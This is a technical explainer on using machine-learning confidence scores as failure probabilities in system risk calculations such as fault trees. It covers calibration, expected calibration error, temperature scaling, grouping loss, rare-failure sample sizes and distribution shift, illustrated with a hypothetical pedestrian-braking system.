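# Using model confidence scores as probabilities in system-level risk calculations

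## What does a risk calculation need, and what does a model's score supply?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely a complex system is to cause harm. Analysts trace the harm back to smaller events, such as a valve sticking or an operator misreading a gauge, find a probability for each one, and combine those probabilities according to the system's design. For valves and pumps, the probabilities usually come from records of past failures. Many newer systems also contain learned components (components trained on data), such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Such a component usually attaches a confidence score to each output, a number from 0 to 1 meant to express how likely that output is to be right. Because the score looks like a probability, an engineer who needs a failure probability for the network might use one minus the score. Whether that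 is legitimate depends on what the probabilities in a risk calculation represent.

### Hazards, events and trees

Engineers in the American missile and space programmes developed the main tools of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in the early 1960s. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), a NASA manual by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, recounts that NASA largely avoided numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986, because an early calculation for Apollo had given a very low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. The nuclear industry took up PRA after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

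The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's description of its *Level 3 PRA Project* gives the traditional definition of risk as likelihood multiplied by consequence. Many analysts prefer Kaplan and Garrick's (1981) definition, which the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* adopts. In that definition, risk is the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? A confidence score could help answer only the second question.

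The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* sets out the steps for a reactor. Analysts first specify the hazard they want to prevent, which is damage to the fuel in the core. They list initiating events, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. Then they work out which sequences of further failures would lead from each event to core damage. For each sequence, they multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities of the failures that follow, and they add the results for sequences that end the same way.

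Two kinds of diagram organise this work. An event tree starts from the initiating event and runs forward, with a branch at each safety system for success and for failure. Each branch has a probability conditional on everything before it: the chance that the backup pump fails, given that the pipe has broken and the main pump has stopped. A fault tree runs the other way. It starts from a failure of the system, the top event, and works down to basic events, which the analyst does not divide any further. Gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, and the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one does. For two events A and B the formulas are:

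P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. If A and B are independent, P(B | A) equals P(B), so the AND gate's probability is P(A) × P(B). *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a formal language for querying fault trees, uses that product for all basic events.

Analysts often simplify the OR gate as well, by dropping the last term. With two failure probabilities of 0.001, the sum is 0.002, while the exact value for independent events is 0.001999. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that the sum is never below the true value, however A and B are related. The plain product for the AND gate can be below it. If B fails whenever A fails, the true value is P(A), and the product can be too small by a factor of a thousand or more.

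### What a failure probability refers to

To use a figure such as 0.001 in a fault tree, the analyst must specify which event it describes, over what exposure, and under what conditions.

The probability of some failures grows with time. Engineers give these failures a rate λ per hour, and the probability of failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when λt is small. A sample of space shuttle data in the NASA handbook includes a burst disk, a seal designed to rupture under excess pressure. Its rate for external leakage is 0.0000255 per hour, which gives a probability of about 0.0055 over 217.5 hours. The table uses the same figure for the disk's failure to burst but applies it only once, so that probability is 0.0000255, less than 1/200 of the leakage probability. Other events, such as a relief valve failing to lift when the pressure passes its limit, have a probability per demand.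 An emergency brake also needs a probability per demand, because it has to work when someone steps into the road.

For a camera-based system, even what counts as a demand has to be defined. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its requirements count misses in two ways. The pedestrian recogniser may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must also miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image. A tree that models collisions needs the miss rate per encounter, which is different from the miss rate per image.

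According to the NASA handbook, a failure rate should also fit the component's particular application and operating environment. The handbook ranks mission data on the component itself as the best source and standard reliability handbooks as the last resort. For a learned component, the relevant condition is the operational profile, or how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use. A pump may fail one day and work the next in what looks like the same situation, whereas most trained networks always give the same answer to exactly the same image. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, argue that such networks still show a kind of random failure, because a slight shift in a pedestrian's position can change the output unpredictably. On that view, the randomness in "1 miss in 1,000" comes mostly from which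 images the network receives. A different mix of roads and weather gives a different miss rate, even if the network is unchanged.

### What a learned component puts out

A classifier first computes one raw value for each possible class. The softmax function then turns these values into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(j) = e^z(j) / Σ e^z(k)

where z(j) is the raw value for class j and the sum runs over all classes. Raw values of 4, 1 and 0 for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road" become about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest of these is the confidence score, here 0.936, and the simplest measure of uncertainty is one minus it, 0.064. Nothing in the formula makes 0.064 the frequency of anything. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain why the scores tend to run high: the training labels put all the probability on the correct class, so training rewards a network for answers close to 1.

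Engineers can also train an ensemble, which is several networks for the same task, and compare their outputs. The average of the networks' probabilities is another confidence score, and the variance of those probabilities is one measure of how much the networks disagree. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends ensembles or Bayesian methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data could reduce. The rest, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from sources such as sensor noise or a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Large disagreement is a reason for caution, but a variance of 0.04 does not mean that 4% of outputs are wrong.

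An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how unlike the training data an input appears to be. SMIRK's detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and then rebuild its training images. It rebuilds familiar images well and strange ones usually badly, so the size of the rebuilding error can serve as the score. The error has no natural upper limit, but engineers can rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which makes it look like a probability too. The score still describes the input, and a network may well be right about a strange image or wrong about an ordinary one. The National Academies report adds that detectors of this kind can miss novelty if new objects differ from old ones in a way that never varied in the training data.

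### Calibration and how to measure it

Of these outputs, the confidence score has the most direct claim to be a probability, and calibration is the property that would justify the claim. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the usual definition: for every value c,

P(output is correct | confidence = c) = c

If a calibrated model gives ten images a confidence of 0.7 each, about seven of its answers should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of outputs with the same score, so a single output cannot show whether a model is calibrated.

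The common measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the outputs into bins of similar confidence, usually 15 of them according to *Beyond ECE* (2026), and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × | accuracy(b) − confidence(b) |

where n(b) is the number of outputs in bin b and N is the total. Pavlovic works through nine images of cats, dogs and toads with five bins, two of which stay empty:

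| Confidence | Outputs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

Weighted by the number of outputs, the gaps average to an ECE of about 0.104.

ECE has weaknesses that matter for rare failures. It depends on the number of bins, and *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when accuracy is high, a model with uniformly high confidence can have a deceptively low ECE. For example, a detector that always has confidence 1 and is right 999 times in 1,000 has an ECE of only 0.001. But one minus its confidence is 0, and using that as its failure probability under an AND gate makes the calculated probability of system failure 0 too.

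### From a score at run time to a rate at design time

A fault tree needs a probability for each basic event before the system goes into service, and that probability has to cover all the inputs the system will receive. A model produces a confidence score only after an input arrives, and the score applies to that input alone. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) note in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* that analysts in practice fix the probabilities in a fault tree at design time, and that estimating failure probabilities during operation is uncommon under traditional safety standards. They also distinguish an uncertainty of 100%, which means that nobody can tell whether the failure is present, from a failure probability of 100%, which means that it definitely is.

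Calibration provides a bridge between the score and the rate. Among outputs with confidence c, a calibrated model is wrong in a share 1 − c of cases. Averaging over all the scores that occur in use gives

error rate = average of (1 − confidence)

Suppose a calibrated detector processes 10,000 scenes, 9,000 by day with confidence 0.99 and 1,000 by night with confidence 0.9. The expected number of errors is 90 + 100, an error rate of 1.9%. If night scenes double to 2,000 of the 10,000, the rate rises to 2.8%. The risk calculation therefore has to average over the operational profile, and the scores have to stay calibrated there. A change of conditions can make them miscalibrated.

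Researchers use this relation to estimate accuracy without labels. *Estimating Multi-label Accuracy using Labelset Distributions* (2022) treats a binary classifier's confidence in a prediction as the expected accuracy of that prediction. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) average confidence over a set of unlabelled images, such as images from a hospital whose scanner settings differ from those in the training data. Raw softmax scores would make the estimate too optimistic, so they first adjust the scores on labelled data until the estimated performance matches the measured performance.

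In Pavlovic's nine-image example, the model is imperfectly calibrated, so the average of one minus confidence is 0.284 while the actual error rate is 0.333 (three of nine wrong). Overconfidence in the top bin and underconfidence in the middle bin partly cancel. In general, on the data used to compute the ECE, the average can differ from the error rate by up to the ECE. This bound helps little with rare events, because with an ECE of 0.01, scores that imply an error rate of 0.001 are compatible with a true rate of 0.011.

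There is also the matter of which errors the average counts. If seven of ten images show cats, Pavlovic observes, a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of 0. Now imagine a million road scenes, a thousand of them with a pedestrian, and a detector that always reports an empty road with confidence 0.999. It is perfectly calibrated and its error rate is 1 in 1,000. It also misses every pedestrian. The fault tree needs the miss rate among scenes that contain a pedestrian, and for that the probability given to "pedestrian" must itself be calibrated, whether or not it is the largest. Writing p for that probability,

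miss rate = (sum of p over scenes where the detector reports no pedestrian) / (sum of p over all scenes)

For the useless detector both sums are 1,000, and the formula correctly gives 1. Even this formula is hard to apply to detectors that draw boxes around objects, because a pedestrian without a box may have no recorded score.

Aravantinos and Schlicht would avoid much of this difficulty. They argue that a fault is either present or absent, so a continuous score matters for safety only as a means of detecting faults. They propose setting a threshold on the score and counting how many faults it catches. This is a sensible way to assess a monitor, a component that watches the system while it runs, because the count is a measured frequency and nobody has to decide what a score of 0.8 means.

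### A braking system with two detectors

In a hypothetical emergency braking system, a camera detector uses a neural network to look for pedestrians, and a separate detector looks for them with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Either detector can trigger the brakes. The top event is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path. This happens only if both detectors miss the pedestrian, so the fault tree is a single AND gate with two basic events. An encounter is one occasion when the car has to brake for a pedestrian, however many images the camera takes. Each detector misses the pedestrian in 1 of 1,000 encounters. An OOD monitor also checks the camera images and can slow the car when they look unfamiliar.

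SMIRK has similar parts in a different arrangement. Its radar must first find an object less than four seconds from collision, and only then does the network check the camera image for a pedestrian. A miss by either prevents braking, so the two misses combine through an OR gate. With the invented miss rates, this arrangement would fail in about 2 of 1,000 encounters. SMIRK's OOD detector also works in the opposite direction, rejecting unfamiliar images so that the car does not brake for something that isn't there. Borg and colleagues were cautious because they judged that needless emergency braking can be fatal and that the driver cannot counteract it.

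For the invented system, the plain product gives

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one failure in 1,000,000 encounters, before any credit for the monitor. A fleet with 100,000 such encounters a year would expect one failure in ten years. With the camera detector alone it would expect a hundred failures every year.

Almost all of the apparent safety comes from multiplying the two detectors' miss rates, and several questions about that step remain open. Did the figure of 1 in 1,000 come from counting missed pedestrians, or from averaging the detectors' own confidence scores? If it came from scores, did anyone check them on the rare misses, or only on average? Does the figure still hold at night, in snow, or in a city absent from both detectors' training data? When the camera has just missed someone, does the other detector still miss only 1 in 1,000? And if the monitor reports an out-of-distribution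 (OOD) score of 0.8, does that justify changing any probability in the tree?

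## When does a confidence score match the real error rate?

Even if the camera detector in the braking system meets the same mix of roads, weather and pedestrians in use as in its calibration data, three more conditions must hold for one minus its score to give the probability that a fault tree needs. The scores must be calibrated, both overall and within the groups of situations that the calculation treats separately. The calibration data must contain enough cases to reveal failures as rare as the target rate. The error that the score describes must also be the one that causes harm.

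### A proposal to put error probabilities into hazard rates

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed treating a classifier's errors like hardware failures. Some safety standards set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency at which a dangerous situation may arise. Engineers can estimate failure probabilities for hardware and check the result against such limits. They have no practical way to do this for new software, so the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, relies on a rigorous development process instead. A trained classifier will always make some errors because it generalises from examples, but its developers can measure how often. Kaindl and Kramer argue that this error rate could be used in the hazard calculation, and that the safety case for a learned component might then be better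 than the usual one for ordinary software.

Their abstract names two sources for the number: controlled experiments, and the probabilities that the classifier itself puts out. The body of the paper develops only the experiments. Developers measure the error and add a margin, so that with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ measured error + f(H, D, δ)

where D is the training data, H is the set of models that training could have produced, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If the bound is too high, they add training data, especially near misses, and start again. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge two difficulties. For deep networks, the bounds available in 2020 were still orders of magnitude away from the measured error. The mathematics also assumes that training and use draw on the same distribution, and hand-picked near misses change the mix.

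So even this proposal relies on a bound on measured errors and makes no real use of the classifier's own scores. The scores remain attractive because they vary with the input. Kaindl and Kramer expect a classifier's error probability to depend on circumstances, just as hardware has different failure probabilities at different temperatures. One cannot tell from a measured average that the scene ahead is hard.

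*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) shows where a confidence score would enter a system-level risk calculation. It builds fault trees for an autonomous underwater vehicle, and its safety requirements include a minimum classifier reliability for critical objects. Analysts repeatedly adjust the probabilities of the basic events until the risk of the top event is tolerable, so an error in the classifier's figure would also distort the requirements for the other parts of the system.

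### Correcting the raw scores

Engineers usually correct miscalibrated scores after training, without changing the network. For a detector with a single raw value z, Platt scaling replaces the score with

1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

and chooses a and b on labelled images that the network did not see in training. Temperature scaling is a simpler relative for any number of classes. It divides every raw value by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the raw values 4, 1 and 0 for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road" become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "pedestrian" falls from 0.936 to 0.736. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. To choose T, engineers minimise the average of −log p over the labelled images, where p is the probability given to the correct label. This penalty grows steeply for confident mistakes, which pushes T above 1 if the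 network is overconfident.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made temperature scaling the standard method for correcting confidence scores. It reported that the accurate, deep networks of the time were much more overconfident than older, smaller ones. A 110-layer network trained to sort small photographs into 100 classes had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%, and temperature scaling cut it to 1.26%. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 adjustable weights overfitted the held-out images used to tune it and raised the ECE to 25.49%.

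Newer image classifiers can instead be underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that ConvNeXt, a recent design with 86.2% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.094. If it was underconfident at every score, its scores would have implied an average error rate of about 23%, when the actual rate was 13.8%. A risk calculation using those scores would overestimate the risk, which is the safer error, but an engineer would need labelled data to know this. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models and concluded that discouraging extreme scores during training is unnecessary if the scores are corrected afterwards.

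The held-out images matter because a network's behaviour on its training data is a poor guide to its behaviour on new data. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven models that rebuild a scene in three dimensions from images. When the part that produces the confidence was fully trained, it was calibrated on the training images but overconfident on new ones. Across the seven models, overconfidence was largest where the models were most confident, which is where a safety analyst would hope to find the smallest failure probabilities.

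Temperature scaling can fail when errors are rare. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the network makes no errors on the calibration images, the penalty keeps falling as T approaches 0. In that limit every confidence becomes 1, so every failure probability becomes 0. A very good detector and a small calibration set are enough to cause this. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never make the network more confident than it was. When there are no calibration errors, this prevents failure probabilities of 0 but leaves the raw scores unchanged.

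### Right on average, wrong by day and by night

A correction fitted to a whole dataset balances the errors of different situations against each other. Suppose a detector reports a clear road with confidence 0.99 in 10,000 scenes:

| | Scenes | Missed pedestrians | Actual miss probability | One minus the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 8,000 | 20 | 0.25% | 1% |
| Night | 2,000 | 80 | 4% | 1% |
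| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1% |

The detector is perfectly calibrated across all scenes taken together, but its score overstates the probability of a miss fourfold by day and understates it fourfold at night. A fault tree for the average scene therefore uses the correct probability as long as one scene in five is at night. An event tree with a separate branch for night driving does not, because the probability of a miss at night is four times what the score implies.

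Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give a medical version. Among people to whom a calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6, 60% have cancer, but the group may consist of some people who all have it and others of whom only 20% do. The name for this problem is grouping loss, and it appears as a separate term when statisticians break down a model's expected loss:

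expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The irreducible part comes from chance in the outcomes themselves. If the loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among inputs with the same score. For the scenes in the table it is at least

0.8 × (0.0025 − 0.01)² + 0.2 × (0.04 − 0.01)² = 0.000225

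The square root is 0.015, so the typical distance between the score's failure probability and the true one is larger than the failure probability itself. Differences among the night scenes would increase that distance.

Platt and temperature scaling cannot distinguish a day scene from a night scene with the same raw values, because any correction based only on those values gives both scenes the same new score. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a perfectly calibrated model assigns the same score to cases with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

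To look for grouping loss in 15 image classifiers, Perez-Lebel and colleagues took images with similar scores, used a decision tree to divide them into regions, and compared accuracy across the regions. On paintings, toys, origami and other unusual renderings of familiar objects, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, which remained after recalibration. On ordinary photographs like those in the training data, they found little or none. Similarly, a text classifier showed grouping loss only on topics absent from its fine-tuning. These results are somewhat reassuring for the best case considered here, but the method gives only a lower bound on grouping loss, and it averages over all the images, so a small group such as wheelchair users at night would hardly affect the result.

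Other work finds large differences without any obvious change of conditions. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), one model's overconfidence, averaged over 100 splits of the data, ranged from 0.017 to 0.116 across groups defined by ethnicity and education. In the audit of 3D models, a correction with two constants removed most of the overconfidence for each dataset as a whole but not for single scenes. The auditors found no way to predict a scene's spread of errors without labels from that scene.

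The spread is harmless for some purposes. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows that grouping loss does not affect decisions if all the true probabilities lie on the same side of the decision threshold, and that it is most likely to cause wrong decisions when the calibrated score is close to the threshold. If a car brakes whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 10%, probabilities of 0.25% and 4% lead to the same action, but in a risk calculation they lead to results that differ by a factor of 16.

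The obvious remedy is to check calibration within groups. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) describes requirements ranging from calibration over all inputs, to calibration for each group, to calibration for each individual input. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that guarantees for individuals are impossible in general. Multicalibration is an intermediate requirement that a model be approximately calibrated on every group in a chosen collection. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that such a model exists for any collection of large groups, and that it need be only slightly more complex than a description of the groups. Uncertainty wrappers also divide cases into groups. They are separate models that estimate a component's error probability from conditions such as darkness or rain.

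The guarantee applies only to large groups. Images taken at night may form a large group, and so may images taken in rain. But children crossing at night in the rain may appear in only a few dozen images in the whole dataset, too few to check a small failure probability.

### How many cases a rare failure needs

Suppose the target is one missed pedestrian in 10,000, a probability of 0.0001. An ECE of 0.01 is slightly better than temperature scaling achieved on the two networks above, but it is 100 times the target. The real error rate could therefore be about 100 times the target even when the scores appear to meet it.

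An engineer could ignore the scores and count misses instead, but counting has limits too. If each encounter ends in a miss with probability p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no miss in n encounters is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n cases without a failure is about 3/n. Ten thousand encounters without a miss therefore show only that the rate is probably below 0.0003, which is three times the target. Lowering the limit to 0.0001 takes 30,000 encounters without a miss, or about 47,000 with one miss.

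To be likely to pass such a test, a detector must also be much better than the target. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of missing none in 30,000 encounters. One that misses one in 100,000 has a chance of about 74%.

Drug regulators work with the same limits. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, explains that the rule sets an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. Analysts can also apply it to subgroups, such as one sex or age band. If 2,000 of the 10,000 error-free encounters took place at night, the limit for night driving is 0.0015, five times the overall limit. Checking a score of 0.9999 requires the same number of cases, and only outputs with that score count. Thirty video frames of one pedestrian are closer to one case than to thirty, because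 the frames are not independent.

ECE works poorly at this scale, partly because chance inflates it. It ignores the direction of each bin's gap, so positive and negative gaps cannot cancel. If a perfectly calibrated model produces 100 outputs with confidence 0.9, the number of correct ones will usually not be exactly 90, and the measured gap will average about 0.024 although the true gap is 0. With 10,000 outputs at confidence 0.9999, the average gap from chance alone is about 0.00007, nearly as large as the 0.0001 failure probability being tested. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) describes this upward bias and a way to subtract an estimate of it.

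Binning can also make the measured expected calibration error (ECE) too low. With 15 bins of equal width, the top bin runs from about 0.933 to 1, so it groups scores that imply one failure in 16 with scores that imply one in 10,000. Overconfidence at one end of the bin can then offset underconfidence at the other. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the measured ECE can be too high or too low, depending on the number of samples and bins, and that more bins do not always help.

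Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate calibration error without bins. They train a second model to recalibrate the first and use the improvement on unseen data as the estimate. Their method was among the most accurate of 17 on two-class problems where they knew the true calibration error. On average, though, the estimate is at or below the true error, so a low value can understate the problem. They also prove that no unbiased estimate is possible even in the simplest setting. A safety argument needs an upper limit, and for rare failures a count of misses provides one more directly.

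### The error and the hazard

A detector could pass all these checks and still supply the wrong number, because most classifiers are calibrated for wrong labels in general. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that the safety requirements should determine which faults to count. They replace "false negative" with separate entries for a missed pedestrian and a missed bicycle, and "bad classification" with entries such as "car mistaken for a pedestrian" and "pedestrian mistaken for a car". They also separate orientation errors by size, because an error of a few degrees may be tolerable.

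For the raw values 4, 1 and 0, one minus the confidence is 0.064. If the car brakes for both cyclists and pedestrians, though, confusing the two is harmless. The dangerous possibility is that the road is empty, which has a probability of 0.017, so using 0.064 would overstate the danger almost fourfold. But the usual calibration check covers only the winning class and, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out, doesn't test small probabilities such as 0.017.

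For detectors that draw boxes around objects, one minus the confidence score can understate the share of objects missed. Suppose a camera passes 1,000 pedestrians and the detector draws 950 boxes, each with confidence 0.98. Of these boxes, 931 each contain a different pedestrian and 19 contain none, so the scores are calibrated. One minus the score is 0.02, which is the share of boxes that are false alarms. But the detector has missed 69 pedestrians, or 6.9%. Correcting the 950 scores can't recover this miss rate, so measuring it requires labeling the pedestrians independently and counting the misses.

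A component can also stop working altogether. Kaindl and Kramer distinguish an error, which is a wrong answer, from a failure, in which the component can no longer do its job. They note that the computer running the network can also cause a failure. A crashed processor produces no confidence score, so the fault tree needs a separate basic event for it.

Once the right errors have been separated from the rest, their harm still varies. Analysts sometimes multiply an average error rate by an average harm, but the exact formula has another term:

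average of (error × harm) = average error × average harm + covariance of error and harm

The covariance is positive if errors are more common where they do more damage. In the day and night example, if a miss at night does three times the harm of a miss by day, the average harm of a miss, weighted by scenes, is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The estimate for 100 misses is therefore 140 units of harm. But 20 of the misses happen by day and 80 at night, so the actual total is 20 × 1 + 80 × 3 = 260. The estimate is too low by almost half, even though the error rate is exactly right. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists estimating the harm of each event among the open problems in certification, so analysts may not have the figures for this correction.

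All these counts also depend on knowing the right answer. Most datasets have one label per image, often the majority vote of several people, which hides any disagreement among them. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, used photographs with about 51 human labels each, and pairs of sentences with 100 judgements each on whether one follows from the other. For nine combinations of model and dataset, he fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the full spread of human answers. Measured against that spread, the single-label temperature gave a worse Brier score (a measure of squared error) every time, by 0.002 to 0.134. It was always too low, which left the models too confident.

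The gaps for photographs were only 0.002 to 0.003, and the largest gaps for sentences came from a dataset on which the models were right about half the time. The average effect may therefore be small for a camera system, but it concentrates in ambiguous cases. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset in which annotators split 70 to 30 over one cluster of points. Temperature scaling on the majority labels reduced the ECE measured with those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, so an engineer who looked only at those labels would have seen an improvement. But the ECE measured against labels drawn from the annotators' actual answers rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

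Tao and colleagues found a simple remedy, which is to fit the temperature to one randomly chosen human label per image instead of the majority vote. On photographs with many human labels, this reduced one network's ECE from 4.29% to about 1.5%. For a pedestrian detector, this only partly solves the problem, because the annotators can all be wrong about what is on the road. If they all overlook the same person in the dark, the detector's miss counts as a correct answer, and finding the mistake takes another sensor or a better recording.

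## Do calibrated scores stay calibrated when conditions change?

A model is calibrated for a particular mix of cases. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that a classifier is unlikely to stay well calibrated when that mix changes. Engineers can correct the scores after some changes without labelling new images, but other changes require new labels, and engineers may not be able to detect them from the images alone.

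### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct answer, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Let p stand for probabilities in the calibration data and q for probabilities when the model is in use.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Correction | What the correction needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each kind of input occurs, p(x) | What each input implies, p(y given x) | Reweight the calibration cases | Calibration cases for every kind of input met in use |
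| Label shift | How often each class occurs, p(y) | How each class looks, p(x given y) | Rescale the scores | Examples of every class, and the new class frequencies |
| Concept shift | What an input implies, p(y given x) | Nothing that an engineer can rely on | Recalibrate or retrain | Labels from the new conditions |

More night driving is mostly a covariate shift. Label shift occurs when pedestrians become more common but look the same as before. A vague shape is then more likely to be a person, but the class frequencies fully determine that change. Concept shift is any other change in how likely a given image is to show a person. For example, a dim upright shape at the kerb might be a person in 1 of 100 cases in one town and in 10 of 100 in another, because people in the second town wait at the kinds of spots where the first town has bollards.

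Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) argue in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that label shift suits problems in which the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms or an object causes its image. They add that correcting a model from unlabelled data requires some assumption about what has stayed the same.

### When the mix of inputs changes

Calibration can fail under covariate shift, where the mix of images changes but the probability of each outcome given the image stays the same. The detector that missed pedestrians in 0.25% of day scenes and 4% of night scenes was calibrated only because one scene in five was at night. If half the scenes are at night, its average miss probability rises to 2.125%, but its score still implies 1%.

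Importance weighting corrects this. If P(error | x) is the same in both settings, then

error rate in use = Σ q(x) × P(error | x) = Σ p(x) × w(x) × P(error | x), where w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

The second step only multiplies and divides by p(x). The result is an average over the old calibration data, with each case counted w(x) times, so the old labels are enough. In the example, each day scene gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each night scene gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 20 day misses and 80 night misses therefore count as 212.5 in 10,000, or 2.125%.

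The division fails wherever p(x) is 0. Weighting therefore requires what *JAWS* (2022) states as a formal condition: any input that can occur in use must also be possible in the calibration data. If the calibration data contain no snow, no weight can supply the missing error rate. Rare conditions are nearly as bad. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 calibration scenes show snow, and that snow makes up 10% of scenes in use. Each snow scene gets a weight of 100 and every other scene about 0.9. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

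(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which here gives about 925, so weighting has cost more than nine tenths of the data. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes the same loss of reliability. In addition, everything the estimate contains about snow comes from ten images.

Engineers can estimate the weights from unlabelled images, but Lipton and colleagues note that the usual kernel methods perform poorly on data with as many dimensions as images. A poor result after weighting is therefore hard to interpret. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) does not conclude that p(y | x) has changed just because one set of estimated weights has failed.

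### When the classes become more or less common

The correction for label shift follows from Bayes' rule, which *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) writes for a classifier as

p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / p(x)

Dividing this formula for the positive class by the same formula for the negative class removes p(x):

odds given x = [p(x | positive) / p(x | negative)] × [p(positive) / p(negative)]

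Under label shift the first bracket does not change, so

new odds = old odds × (new class odds / old class odds)

Suppose a detector is calibrated on data where 1% of cases are positive, and it gives a score of 0.5. If 5% of cases are positive instead, the class odds rise from 1/99 to 1/19, which multiplies the odds for that score by 99/19, or about 5.21. The score's odds rise from 1 to 5.21, so the corrected score is 5.21/6.21, or about 0.84. Small probabilities grow by almost the whole factor. If the detector reports an empty road but gives a 0.001 probability that a pedestrian is present, the corrected probability is about 0.0052, so a fault tree that uses the old score understates the risk by a factor of about five.

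A counted miss rate is more robust than a calibrated score. Lipton and colleagues prove that if each class looks the same as before, a fixed classifier gives each answer as often as before within that class. So a detector that missed 1 in 1,000 pedestrians still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing each one, even if the car encounters five times as many.

Class frequencies often change in medicine, and *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists season and how cases are selected for a dataset among the usual causes. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a model that predicts antibiotic resistance before laboratory results arrive, lets an outside hospital enter its own resistance rate and rescales the predictions to match. This rescaling is correct only if the features of resistant cases, and those of susceptible cases, are distributed the same way at every hospital.

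If nobody knows the new frequency, Lipton and colleagues estimate it from the classifier's answers. For two classes,

share flagged = q × hit rate + (1 − q) × false alarm rate

where q is the new share of positive cases. The hit rate and the false alarm rate carry over from the old data, so one can solve for q. The classifier need not be calibrated for this, but its hit rate must differ from its false alarm rate. The scores that the engineer then rescales do have to be calibrated.

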